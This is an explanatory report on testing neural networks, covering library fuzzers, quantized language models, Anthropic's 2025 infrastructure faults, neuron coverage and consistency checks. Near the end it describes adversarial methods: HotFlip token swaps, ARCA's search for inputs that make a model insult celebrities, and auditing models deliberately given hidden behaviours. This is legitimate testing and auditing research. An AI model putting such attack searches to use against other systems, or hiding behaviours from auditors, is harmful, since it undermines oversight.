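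Muffin found 18 bugs in current library versions, in addition to 25 crashes. Twelve of the 18 were in the forward calculation, which produces a network's output. In a later comparison in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025), Muffin found no NaN or inconsistency bugs, while the paper's new tool found 175. The paper lists random fluctuation and different implementations among the main causes of those 175, so some may be harmless variation that a developer would decline to fix.

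Bugs that users have already reported provide a stricter test, because harmless differences can't inflate the total. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (2023) ran three library fuzzers on versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch with known bugs. The fuzzers missed 235 (91%) of the 257 bugs they should have been able to find.

Compilers, which translate a network into instructions for a particular chip, are another source of faults. NNSmith, a tool by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2022), generates small networks by combining operations at random, compiles them and compares the results. The combinations must be valid, because a compiler rejects, for example, a multiplication of matrices whose sizes don't match. While GRIST uses gradients to find inputs that produce NaN or infinite values, NNSmith uses them to find inputs that avoid these values, because two compiled networks that both return NaN appear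 to agree even if one of the compilers has a bug.

### Quantized language models

Quantization can change a language model's answers in the same way as a digit classifier's, by changing which of two nearly tied options scores higher. But a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a long answer has many more chances to change. Suppose that the original and quantized models always choose the most likely token, and that quantization changes the choice at 0.1% of positions. The probability of at least one change is 9.5% for an answer of 100 tokens and 63% for one of 1,000. After the first change, the two models continue from different text and may never match again.

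Most of these changes may not matter, since "the result is 12" and "we get 12" are equally good. Comparing the full texts would therefore produce many false alarms. A tester can instead compare only the final answers, or give both versions the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token. The second comparison is more sensitive, but it needs a tolerance, and a small difference in probability may not affect users.

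Comparing final answers can reveal changes that an accuracy score doesn't show. Suppose that quantization makes 40 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 35 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, but a differential test would find all 75 changed answers.

Odena and Goodfellow note that even without quantization, a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the computer rounds away each 1, while 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. A test that required identical outputs would fail even when it compared a model with itself.

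### Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025

A production incident at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, involved much larger discrepancies. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made users' reports hard to interpret. The table shows the effects listed by InfoQ (2025) and the kind of comparison that could have exposed each bug.

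| Fault | Effect | Comparison that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different context length (the amount of text a model can take in) | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | The same prompts sent through the public service and directly to a correctly configured server |
| Wrong settings on TPU servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days, Sonnet 4 for about eight | The same prompts on the TPU servers and on another kind of chip |
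| The TPU compiler mistranslated the step that picks likely tokens | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Fast and exact versions of that step on the same scores |

The compiler fault is closest to the problems NNSmith looks for. Before Claude picks a token, the program narrows the choice to the k most probable ones, and on TPUs it used a fast approximate method to do this. Code released on August 25 exposed a hidden compiler bug that sometimes made this method return the wrong tokens. Anthropic withdrew the code from Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code from that model too as a precaution.

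The new code was meant to fix an earlier precision problem that sometimes made the program drop the most likely token. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones. In a simplified example, the most likely token has a score of 10.02. Near 10, bfloat16, the 16-bit format common on AI chips, can store only multiples of 1/16, so it rounds the score to 10. If one part of the program finds a maximum of 10.02 in 32 bits, and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit score is at least that high, the program discards the most likely token.

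A differential test could have caught the compiler fault, but the error depended on details such as how many requests the chip processed together. A fuzzer that altered prompts but always sent them one at a time might never have triggered it. The tester would have had to vary the batch size and model configuration too. The test would also have had to compare the selected tokens or their probabilities instead of the finished text, because Claude normally picks tokens at random and two correct servers can write different answers to the same prompt.

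The corrupted output would have been easier to catch. It included out-of-place characters, such as Thai or Chinese in answers to English questions, and a simple rule can flag many of these without a second system to compare against. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. For the compiler fault, it switched to the exact method with higher precision and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

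Comparing a model's outputs on different chips can't find every cause of worse answers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced a later set of complaints to three changes in products built on the model, including its coding tool. The service that runs the model was unaffected, so the same prompt would have given equally good results on every chip. Catching those faults would have required comparing old and new versions of the whole product.

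### Inputs that the tools had spoiled

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, estimated that on average 42% of the test images generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic were invalid. DeepConcolic solves for inputs that reach chosen neurons. They ran the three tools on four classifiers for MNIST digits and four for SVHN house numbers.

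Dola and colleagues used a variational autoencoder to check which images were valid. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then approximately rebuilds the image from them. When trained only on digits, it rebuilds digits well and other images badly, so they rejected any image that it rebuilt too poorly. For MNIST, they set the cutoff to separate digits from pictures of clothing. For house numbers, they set it to separate the numbers from photographs of animals and vehicles.

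On MNIST, the autoencoder rejected more than 90% of DeepXplore's images with a single altered rectangle, but fewer than 1% of those with several small squares. Among images with changed lighting, it rejected 94% for LeNet-1, 63% for LeNet-5 and under 1% for the other two networks. It rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's images on three digit-recognition networks, and between 9% and 20% on house numbers. It rejected every image from DeepConcolic, which raises the overall average rejection rate.

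Dola and colleagues also found that rejected images can inflate coverage, so a rise in coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the new tests are useful. The first 100 accepted images from DeepXplore covered 36 of LeNet-1's 52 neurons, and adding 100 rejected ones raised this to 42.

An image can be unlike the training data and still be easy to recognize, so Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to judge whether images were valid. They define a valid input as one that a person can confidently label with one of the task's classes. They recruited 220 assessors through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and two assessors looked at each image. Each assessor chose a class or answered that the image showed no digit, house number or real object.

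People accepted many more of the digits than the autoencoder did. The two assessors agreed on the validity of 93 of DeepXplore's 100 MNIST images, judging 75 valid and 18 invalid. Dola and colleagues' autoencoder method rejected 65 of the 75 valid images and accepted all 18 invalid ones, so it agreed with people on only 10 of the 93. It also rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz images that people could read easily. Riccio and Tonella explain that the tools often turn the black background slightly grey, which never happens in MNIST. The 42% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many images a person would reject.

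Across all tools and datasets, two automated validators accepted 84% of the images and matched human judgments 78% of the time. But a valid image may not show an error, because the alteration may have moved it into a different class. The table gives the share of images that people judged valid and, among those, the share that still belonged to the original class. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a second network to generate images, while DeepJanus changes the outline of a digit.

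| Tool | MNIST: valid; same class | SVHN: valid; same class | ImageNet: valid; same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%; 92% | 77%; 79% | 90%; 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%; 99% | 96%; 50% | 100%; 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%; 58% | 90%; 9% | 60%; 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%; 54% | 81%; 46% | 100%; 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%; 93% | 61%; 9% | Not tested |

Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of reports that are clearly real errors. For DeepXplore, it is 75% on MNIST, 61% on SVHN and 85% on ImageNet, but for Sinvad on SVHN it is only 8%. Many of Sinvad's house-number images looked realistic but showed a different digit from the original, so the network's new answer may have been correct. The proportions slightly underestimate real errors, because a network can also misclassify the new digit.

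In another respect, the figures are too favourable to the tools, because Riccio and Tonella discarded images when the two assessors disagreed about validity. This happened for 32 of DeepXplore's 100 SVHN images. Such images arguably don't meet the definition of a valid input, and counting them as invalid would reduce DeepXplore's valid share on SVHN from 77% to 52%.

The study was also narrow. Every seed for the digit tasks was a 5, every ImageNet seed was a pizza, and each tool supplied only 20 ImageNet images. The DLFuzz result on SVHN is particularly hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues found no changed classes in their own check, and the assessors nearly agreed with them on MNIST and ImageNet. SVHN photographs are small and blurry and sometimes include a neighbouring digit, so people may have misread some of the originals too.

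Dola and colleagues reduce false alarms by adding the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, which keeps the search close to images like those in the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid images on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. However, they used the same autoencoder to decide which images were valid, and the human study shows that its scores for DeepXplore's digits can be badly wrong.

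### Whether retraining repaired the networks

The usual repair for a wrong answer near a boundary is to add the failing inputs to the training data. DeepXplore's accuracy gain of 1–3% came from adding 100 images to a training set of 60,000 and training for five more epochs. Guo and colleagues added 114 images from DLFuzz and improved the accuracy of three digit-recognition networks by up to 1.8% within five epochs.

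These gains are surprisingly large, because LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 could gain at most 1.4 and 1.0 percentage points on MNIST's test images before reaching 100%. A gain of 3 points would require either less accurate starting networks or different test images. Neither paper specifies the test images, so it isn't clear that ordinary accuracy improved by this much.

Unlike the DeepXplore experiment, the DLFuzz experiment had no comparison group. Training for five more epochs on the original images might also have improved the networks. The reported improvement of "up to 1.8%" is the best of three results.

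Accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on more fuzzed data can move in opposite directions. In the FuzzInsight experiments, retraining raised accuracy on fuzzed failures by about 77.5 points and lowered it on ordinary images by 0.37 points on average. If a share q of the images in real use resembled those failures, overall accuracy would change by

77.5q − 0.37(1 − q)

points. This is positive when q is above about 0.5%, or one image in 210. The calculation applies only to images as difficult as the saved failures, which the original network nearly always got wrong. It would be a mistake to use the share of all foggy or dark images, because the network already handles many of those correctly. Yang and colleagues also found that retraining lowered ordinary accuracy, so a developer should measure both kinds before replacing a network.

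False alarms can make retraining harmful. If an alteration has turned an image of a 5 into a 6 and the tool still labels the image 5, the developer adds a wrong label to the training data. Majority voting doesn't reliably prevent this.

Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore to look for mislabelled training data. They trained one LeNet-5 on the original MNIST data and another on a copy in which they had relabelled 30% of the 9s as 1s. DeepXplore then generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. By finding the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones.

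In this experiment, many of the disagreements had one known cause, and removing the mislabelled images would have fixed it. But the method needs a second network trained on clean labels, and Pei and colleagues knew which two digits to look at. They don't report how many correctly labelled images the search flagged by mistake. A simpler check would probably have worked at least as well. A tester could have run the clean network, which had learned from the same images with correct labels, on every image labelled 1 and listed those it classified as 9. Because that network was about 99% accurate, this should have found nearly all the mislabelled images without generating new images.

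## Why these methods have done little for large language models

The strongest evidence on coverage in language models comes from Ren and colleagues, who tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Coverage rose almost as much when they made harmless changes as when they introduced errors. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the methods might not carry over to language models, and some of these problems would be much easier to fix than others.

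### Errors compared with harmless noise

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens. In each layer, an attention step combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward step then passes each token through a large set of neurons. Ren and colleagues counted the outputs of both steps as neurons and averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text.

Their models ranged from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to a Llama model with 7 billion. They trained the models for four classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and tested translation and summarization as well. The criteria were neuron coverage (NC), k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, NLC, NLC+ and causality-aware coverage.

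For the classification tasks, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. For the error set, attack programs altered each text until the model's answer changed. The noise set had similar changes to letters or words, but the answer stayed the same. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect the model's answer, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it misjudge whether two questions were equivalent.

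The table shows how many percentage points each set added to the coverage of the original texts. Decoders, such as Llama, generate text one token at a time. Encoders, such as BERT, process text without generating it, and encoder-decoders, such as T5, combine the two.

| Criterion | Decoders: noise; errors | Encoders: noise; errors | Encoder-decoders: noise; errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9; 4.1 | 2.4; 2.6 | 2.8; 3.0 |
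| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8; 4.2 | 2.8; 2.9 | 4.2; 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6; 22.1 | 19.3; 19.8 | 20.8; 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8; 22.6 | 19.4; 20.1 | 20.6; 20.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1; 0.6 | 0.7; 1.0 | 0.5; 0.6 |

On average, errors added about 0.3 points more coverage than noise did. The paper gives this figure as 0.32 in the abstract and 0.28 in the text, and the changes it prints average 0.23, but all three are tiny. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 20 comparisons where coverage still had room to change, excluding NLC and NLC+. But a tester who sees boundary coverage rise by 22 points cannot tell whether the new texts contain 5,000 errors or none.

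Most of the rise in strong activation coverage probably comes from testing more texts. If n texts set a neuron's normal range and m similar texts are then tested, each of the n + m texts is equally likely to produce the neuron's highest activation, so the probability that at least one test text exceeds the range is m/(n + m). If n and m are both 5,000, the expected coverage is 50%, and Ren and colleagues measured between 45% and 50% for the unaltered texts. Another 5,000 unaltered texts would raise the expected coverage to 67%, even if none of them caused an error. The formula also gives 14.3% for LeNet-5 with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, close to the 14.9% that Ma and colleagues measured.

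### What guidance added to text fuzzing

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage helps a fuzzer find errors. Starting from 1,000 texts, they replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words until they had 10,000 new texts. One run altered texts at random. The others kept a text for further changes if it raised coverage on one chosen criterion, except the last run, which kept a text if it raised coverage on any of three.

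| Guidance | Errors in 10,000 texts | Time in seconds | Errors per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not given | – |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 | 16.5 |
| Boundary | 1,815 | 115 | 15.8 |
| Strong activation | 1,801 | 157 | 11.5 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 | 7.7 |

Using all three criteria raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors. This gain is written as 4.56% in the paper's abstract, but the figure in the introduction is 3.35%, which doesn't match any comparison in the results. NC alone added 15 errors, or 0.15 points, which could easily be chance.

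Even the larger gain is hard to attribute to coverage. The random run appears to have altered only the original texts, while the guided runs could alter texts that they had already altered. Several rounds of synonyms and tense changes are more likely than one round to change the model's answer, and to change which answer is right. A run that kept the same number of altered texts at random would have separated the effect of coverage from that of repeated alteration, as it would have for TensorFuzz.

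The jump from 1,815 to 2,045 is even harder to explain because the criteria overlap. An input that takes a neuron above its range for the first time raises both strong activation and boundary coverage, so adding strong activation to boundary coverage shouldn't change which texts the fuzzer keeps. That leaves only NC as an explanation, and NC had almost no effect by itself.

The comparison also gives every method the same number of texts instead of the same time. If the times cover whole runs, NC guidance found errors twice as fast as the combination. Random mutation doesn't calculate coverage, so it would probably have found more errors than the combination in 265 seconds.

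For translation and summarization, Ren and colleagues found that BLEU, a score for how closely an output's wording matches a reference text, fell by 7.11% with random changes and 10.65% with all three criteria. Some of this fall may not come from model errors. If a mutation changes "she sings" to "she sang", a correct translation should change too, and it will then match the old reference less well.

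### Coverage as a measure of variety

The criteria were better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. For the Llama model, boundary coverage was 45.0% for the different texts, 26.3% for a set of the same size made from the small sample, and 36.2% for a larger set made the same way. All three sets scored in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification cases and 18 of 22 translation and summarization cases. In 30 of 33 cases, sets that covered two classes also scored higher than sets that covered one, and the whole ranking was right.

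This could help someone who can label only a few hundred texts and wants them to be varied. Counting the model's answers would be a simpler way to balance the classes, though.

Success rates were similar across model sizes. The criteria correctly ranked the sets by variety in 8 of 11 settings for BERT (110 million parameters), and in 9 of 11 for both T5 (220 million) and the Llama model (7 billion). But the largest open models now have trillions of parameters. The tests also cut inputs off at 128 or 256 tokens, and most of the tasks were classification. People give current models far longer inputs and far less restricted tasks, and we can't tell from these results how coverage would behave under those conditions.

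### Saturation and computing cost

One explanation for the weak results is that coverage fills up too soon. On BERT, 5,000 ordinary texts brought NC to 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5, so altered texts could add almost nothing, though NC was only 83.0% at 0.75. On the Llama model, NC fell from 96.6% to 37.1% as the threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.75. A tester can avoid saturation with a higher threshold, but even then errors added only slightly more coverage than noise in most models.

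Memory and running time are a problem for some criteria but not for others. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, NLC's covariance matrix holds 268 million numbers, or about 1 gigabyte at four bytes each, and 100 such layers would need 107 gigabytes. NC needs only one bit per neuron, or about 0.2 megabytes for the same 100 layers. Ranking every neuron slowed DLFuzz down on ResNet50, but measuring NC doesn't require that ranking.

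Averaging over tokens saves computing resources but loses information. If a neuron outputs 8 on one token in a 200-token text and 0 on the others, its average is 0.04, so NC treats it as inactive. Using the highest activation instead would capture the 8, but coverage would fill up faster because every token would give a neuron another chance to pass the threshold. Researchers could test these engineering choices without inventing a new method.

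### Whether a neuron is a meaningful unit

A deeper objection is that individual neurons may be the wrong things to count. On the superposition view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of neurons, so each neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts. For this reason, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

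A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Once a photograph of a cat had covered this neuron, activating it again with a car would not raise a fuzzer's neuron coverage score. To deal with neurons like this, many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to represent a layer's activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. A tester could measure coverage over those features instead, but the score would depend on how well the additional network had learned them.

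*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the confusing neurons in the early image model to flaws in its design and to weak tools for studying it. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents these figures as preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job and on the minimum activation the researcher includes.

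Other work also supported using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

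That finding doesn't fully answer the objection to coverage, because coverage records when a neuron activates, not what it contributes. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts: text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its contribution has a clear meaning, but a question about password cracking would cover the neuron without testing the model's knowledge of the Bible. The neuron also makes this contribution through negative activations, and NC counts only activations above a positive threshold, so it could miss the neuron completely.

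In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give another reason to change how coverage treats activations. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A coverage criterion limited to those two extremes would ignore most of the activity that has little effect on the output, but it might still fail to separate errors from harmless changes.

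*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If the largest model needed a different random 21.5% of its neurons for each token, 20 tokens would cover 1 − 0.785²⁰ ≈ 99% of them. Real neurons are more selective than that, so coverage should rise more slowly. The figures still show how many neurons can work together on a single token, and NC doesn't record which neurons are active together.

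Tigges and colleagues have also made uncovered neurons easier to reach. They had AI agents describe what each neuron responds to, then used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. DeepXplore's gradient gave no direction for an inactive ReLU neuron, but a tester could now ask a model to write about the topic that neuron responds to. The resulting test suite would cover more topics, but each answer would still need checking.

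If most neurons do have one main function, superposition can't be the main reason coverage guidance has done so little. Counting a better unit might still help, since Ren and colleagues counted only neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post that welcomes the Goodfire results, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether those results hold for models with unpublished designs.

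### Gradient search over tokens

DeepXplore can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no word slightly different from "good" in the same sense. A gradient can still suggest which word to try. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character or word as a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary. The entry for the item present is 1 and the others are 0. If J is the model's error on the text, they estimate the effect of replacing item a with item b at position i as

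∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾,

where xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ and xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ are the entries for a and b. Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives every derivative needed. A text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 20 million possible swaps, and this method scores them all without running the model on each one.

The score is an estimate because the gradient describes a tiny change, while a swap moves all the way from one item to another. Suppose a model turns each word into a number e, the current word has e = 0, and J changes by e − e² as e moves away from 0. The slope at e = 0 is 1, so the score for a word is its e.

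| New word | e | Estimated change in J | Actual change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Second | 2 | +2 | −2 |

The gradient ranks the second word higher, even though swapping it in would reduce the error. A tool can correct such mistakes by shortlisting swaps by score and then running the model on each one. When Ebrahimi and colleagues make several changes, they recalculate the gradient after each one and keep the ten most promising versions of the text.

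The search worked well when it changed individual characters. It made a news classifier choose the wrong class with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles, while altering no more than 10% of the characters. People could still read the altered articles, and their median accuracy in classifying them fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Swapping words was much harder, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes what a film review means. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the model represented the two words similarly and both were the same part of speech. They also excluded common function words and other forms of the same word. Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's answer for only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had got right. The same kind of gradient was available in both experiments, so the main obstacle was finding words that kept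 the meaning.

Searching for disagreement has an additional problem, because two language models from different companies usually divide text into tokens differently. Swapping one token in the first model may correspond to changing several tokens in the second, so the models' gradients can't simply be added together, as DeepXplore adds those of its networks. Versions of the same model normally share a vocabulary, which avoids this problem, but DeepXplore needed many more steps to find disagreements when its networks were similar.

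*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARCA, an algorithm that searches for an input and an output together, without comparing models. The auditor describes a behaviour, such as continuing a French input in English, and ARCA looks for an input and output that fit the description, where the model would produce that output from that input. It found such French inputs, along with insulting statements about celebrities and inputs that led to a particular name.

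With ARCA, the tester must describe the failure before the search starts, whereas DeepXplore can find disagreements that nobody had thought of. ARCA is therefore more useful for checking known worries than for discovering new ones. The agents in the work by Tigges and colleagues suggest another way to search text, which is to let a language model write whole passages instead of swapping tokens one by one. These passages would normally read more naturally than text produced by token swaps.

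### Disagreement between free-form answers

Two language models can explain the same fact in completely different words, so a tester needs a person or another model to judge whether their answers conflict. Digit classifiers are easier to compare because they disagree whenever they give different labels to the same image, such as 4 and 9.

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when real conflicts are rare. Suppose two models conflict on 0.5% of prompts and the judge is right 98% of the time, whether or not the models conflict. In 10,000 prompts, it will flag 49 of the 50 real conflicts and 199 of the 9,950 harmless differences, so about 80% of its reports will be wrong. A guided search can make this worse because it looks for whatever the judge flags, including inputs that only confuse the judge. The judge may also share the models' mistakes, since errors in language models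 are correlated.

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence that two models differ, and the tester has to compare how often each gives the right answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 65% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 1,400 runs of each model on that prompt. Repeating this for every prompt is impractical in a search that tries thousands of them.

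Always choosing the most likely token removes most of the randomness, but it tests the model in a setting that its users may not have. Testers must still compare answers by meaning, because a small change such as quantization can make the wording of a long answer diverge.

On some tasks, a tester can avoid the problem by comparing final numbers in mathematics, running a program against tests, or asking for a probability instead of an essay. These tasks are a large and useful part of what language models do, but they don't include advice, explanations or most conversation.

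### Closed weights

Companies often keep the weights of their best models private, so outside researchers can't use gradient search or neuron coverage on them. Ren and colleagues could test only open models for this reason. But private weights don't explain why the companies themselves would get little benefit from these tools, and outsiders can still study open models with trillions of parameters.

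A developer with the weights and plenty of computing power could solve the engineering problems of choosing suitable thresholds, storing the covariance matrices and searching over tokens. But new activity would still be weak evidence of an error unless a new criterion separated errors from harmless changes much more clearly than the seven that Ren and colleagues tested.

The lack of a test oracle for open-ended text is closer to a problem of principle. More computing power can produce more pairs of answers, but it isn't enough to determine whether two pieces of advice are both acceptable, or whether rewording a question has changed its meaning. Better judges would make fewer mistakes, but they would do so by understanding the task, which is the ability the test was supposed to check without labels.

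### Guided search in a chess engine

Chess has neither problem, because its rules provide exact metamorphic relations and an engine's evaluation is a number. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses both properties to test Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and plays far better than any person. The engine rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

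They used four checks:

- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change the evaluation.
- Swapping the two sides' positions and whose turn it is shouldn't change the evaluation for the player to move.
- Playing the only legal move shouldn't change the evaluation.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should hardly change it.

Leela was usually consistent. Among 400,000 positions from a game database, swapping the two sides changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases. Playing the recommended move changed it by more than 0.05 in 19.5% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.03%. In one of these larger failures, from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, the estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

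Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the most promising candidates, to find more of the large failures. It searched for boards without pawns whose evaluation changed as much as possible when they were rotated or reflected. The table compares three runs of the algorithm to randomly generated boards.

| Change in evaluation | Random boards | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
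|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9%; 8.8%; 8.5% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0%; 1.2%; 0.9% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2%; 0.5%; 0.3% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09%; 0.2%; 0.08% |

The guided search found fewer small failures but many more large ones. Fluri and colleagues describe the gain as up to nine times, and the second run exceeded that for changes above 0.75. The search followed the size of the inconsistency, much as DeepXplore's main term follows the difference between networks, and used no coverage measure.

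Guidance could help more with Leela than in the text experiment by Ren and colleagues. In the text experiment, random mutation alone produced an error in about one text in six, so a fuzzer could find many errors without guidance. Large failures in Leela occurred on only about one random board in 10,000, and the engine's numerical output could be used to measure whether the search was getting closer to one.

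The boards in this search were artificial, with the same four pieces on each side, and such positions are rare in master games. Giving Leela eight times as much search also cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which applies similar symmetries to language models, reports that researchers found another engine, Stockfish, much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. The failures are real, but their frequency in these tests is weak evidence of how often they would decide a game.

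### Consistency checks for language models

Fluri and colleagues applied the same approach to forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked for numbers, so nobody had to compare the meaning of two answers. For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and a forecast of the 100-metre world record shouldn't get slower in later years. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

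| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule for two related events | 68.6% | 58.8% |

To check whether randomness was responsible, they asked exactly the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in the rewording test. They also removed invalid rewordings by hand, but accept they may have missed some. Both models date from 2023, so the figures can't be used to judge current models.

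Improving a model's results on one consistency check didn't make it more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the check on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations for reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trained a model on a fixed set of checks could therefore improve its score while leaving other inconsistencies in place.

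One of their legal experiments did use a model's internals to guide changes to text. A small language model predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation, and the researchers reworded one fact in each case. Rewording a random fact seldom changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model attended to most changed half of the "no violation" predictions and 7% of the "violation" predictions. Attention helped because it showed which part of the input affected the answer, whereas coverage shows only whether an activation is new.

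Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron in a model that has had extra training with the same neuron in the original. In tests on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, the comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours. Like differential testing, this method compares two models, but it compares their weights instead of searching for an input on which their answers differ.
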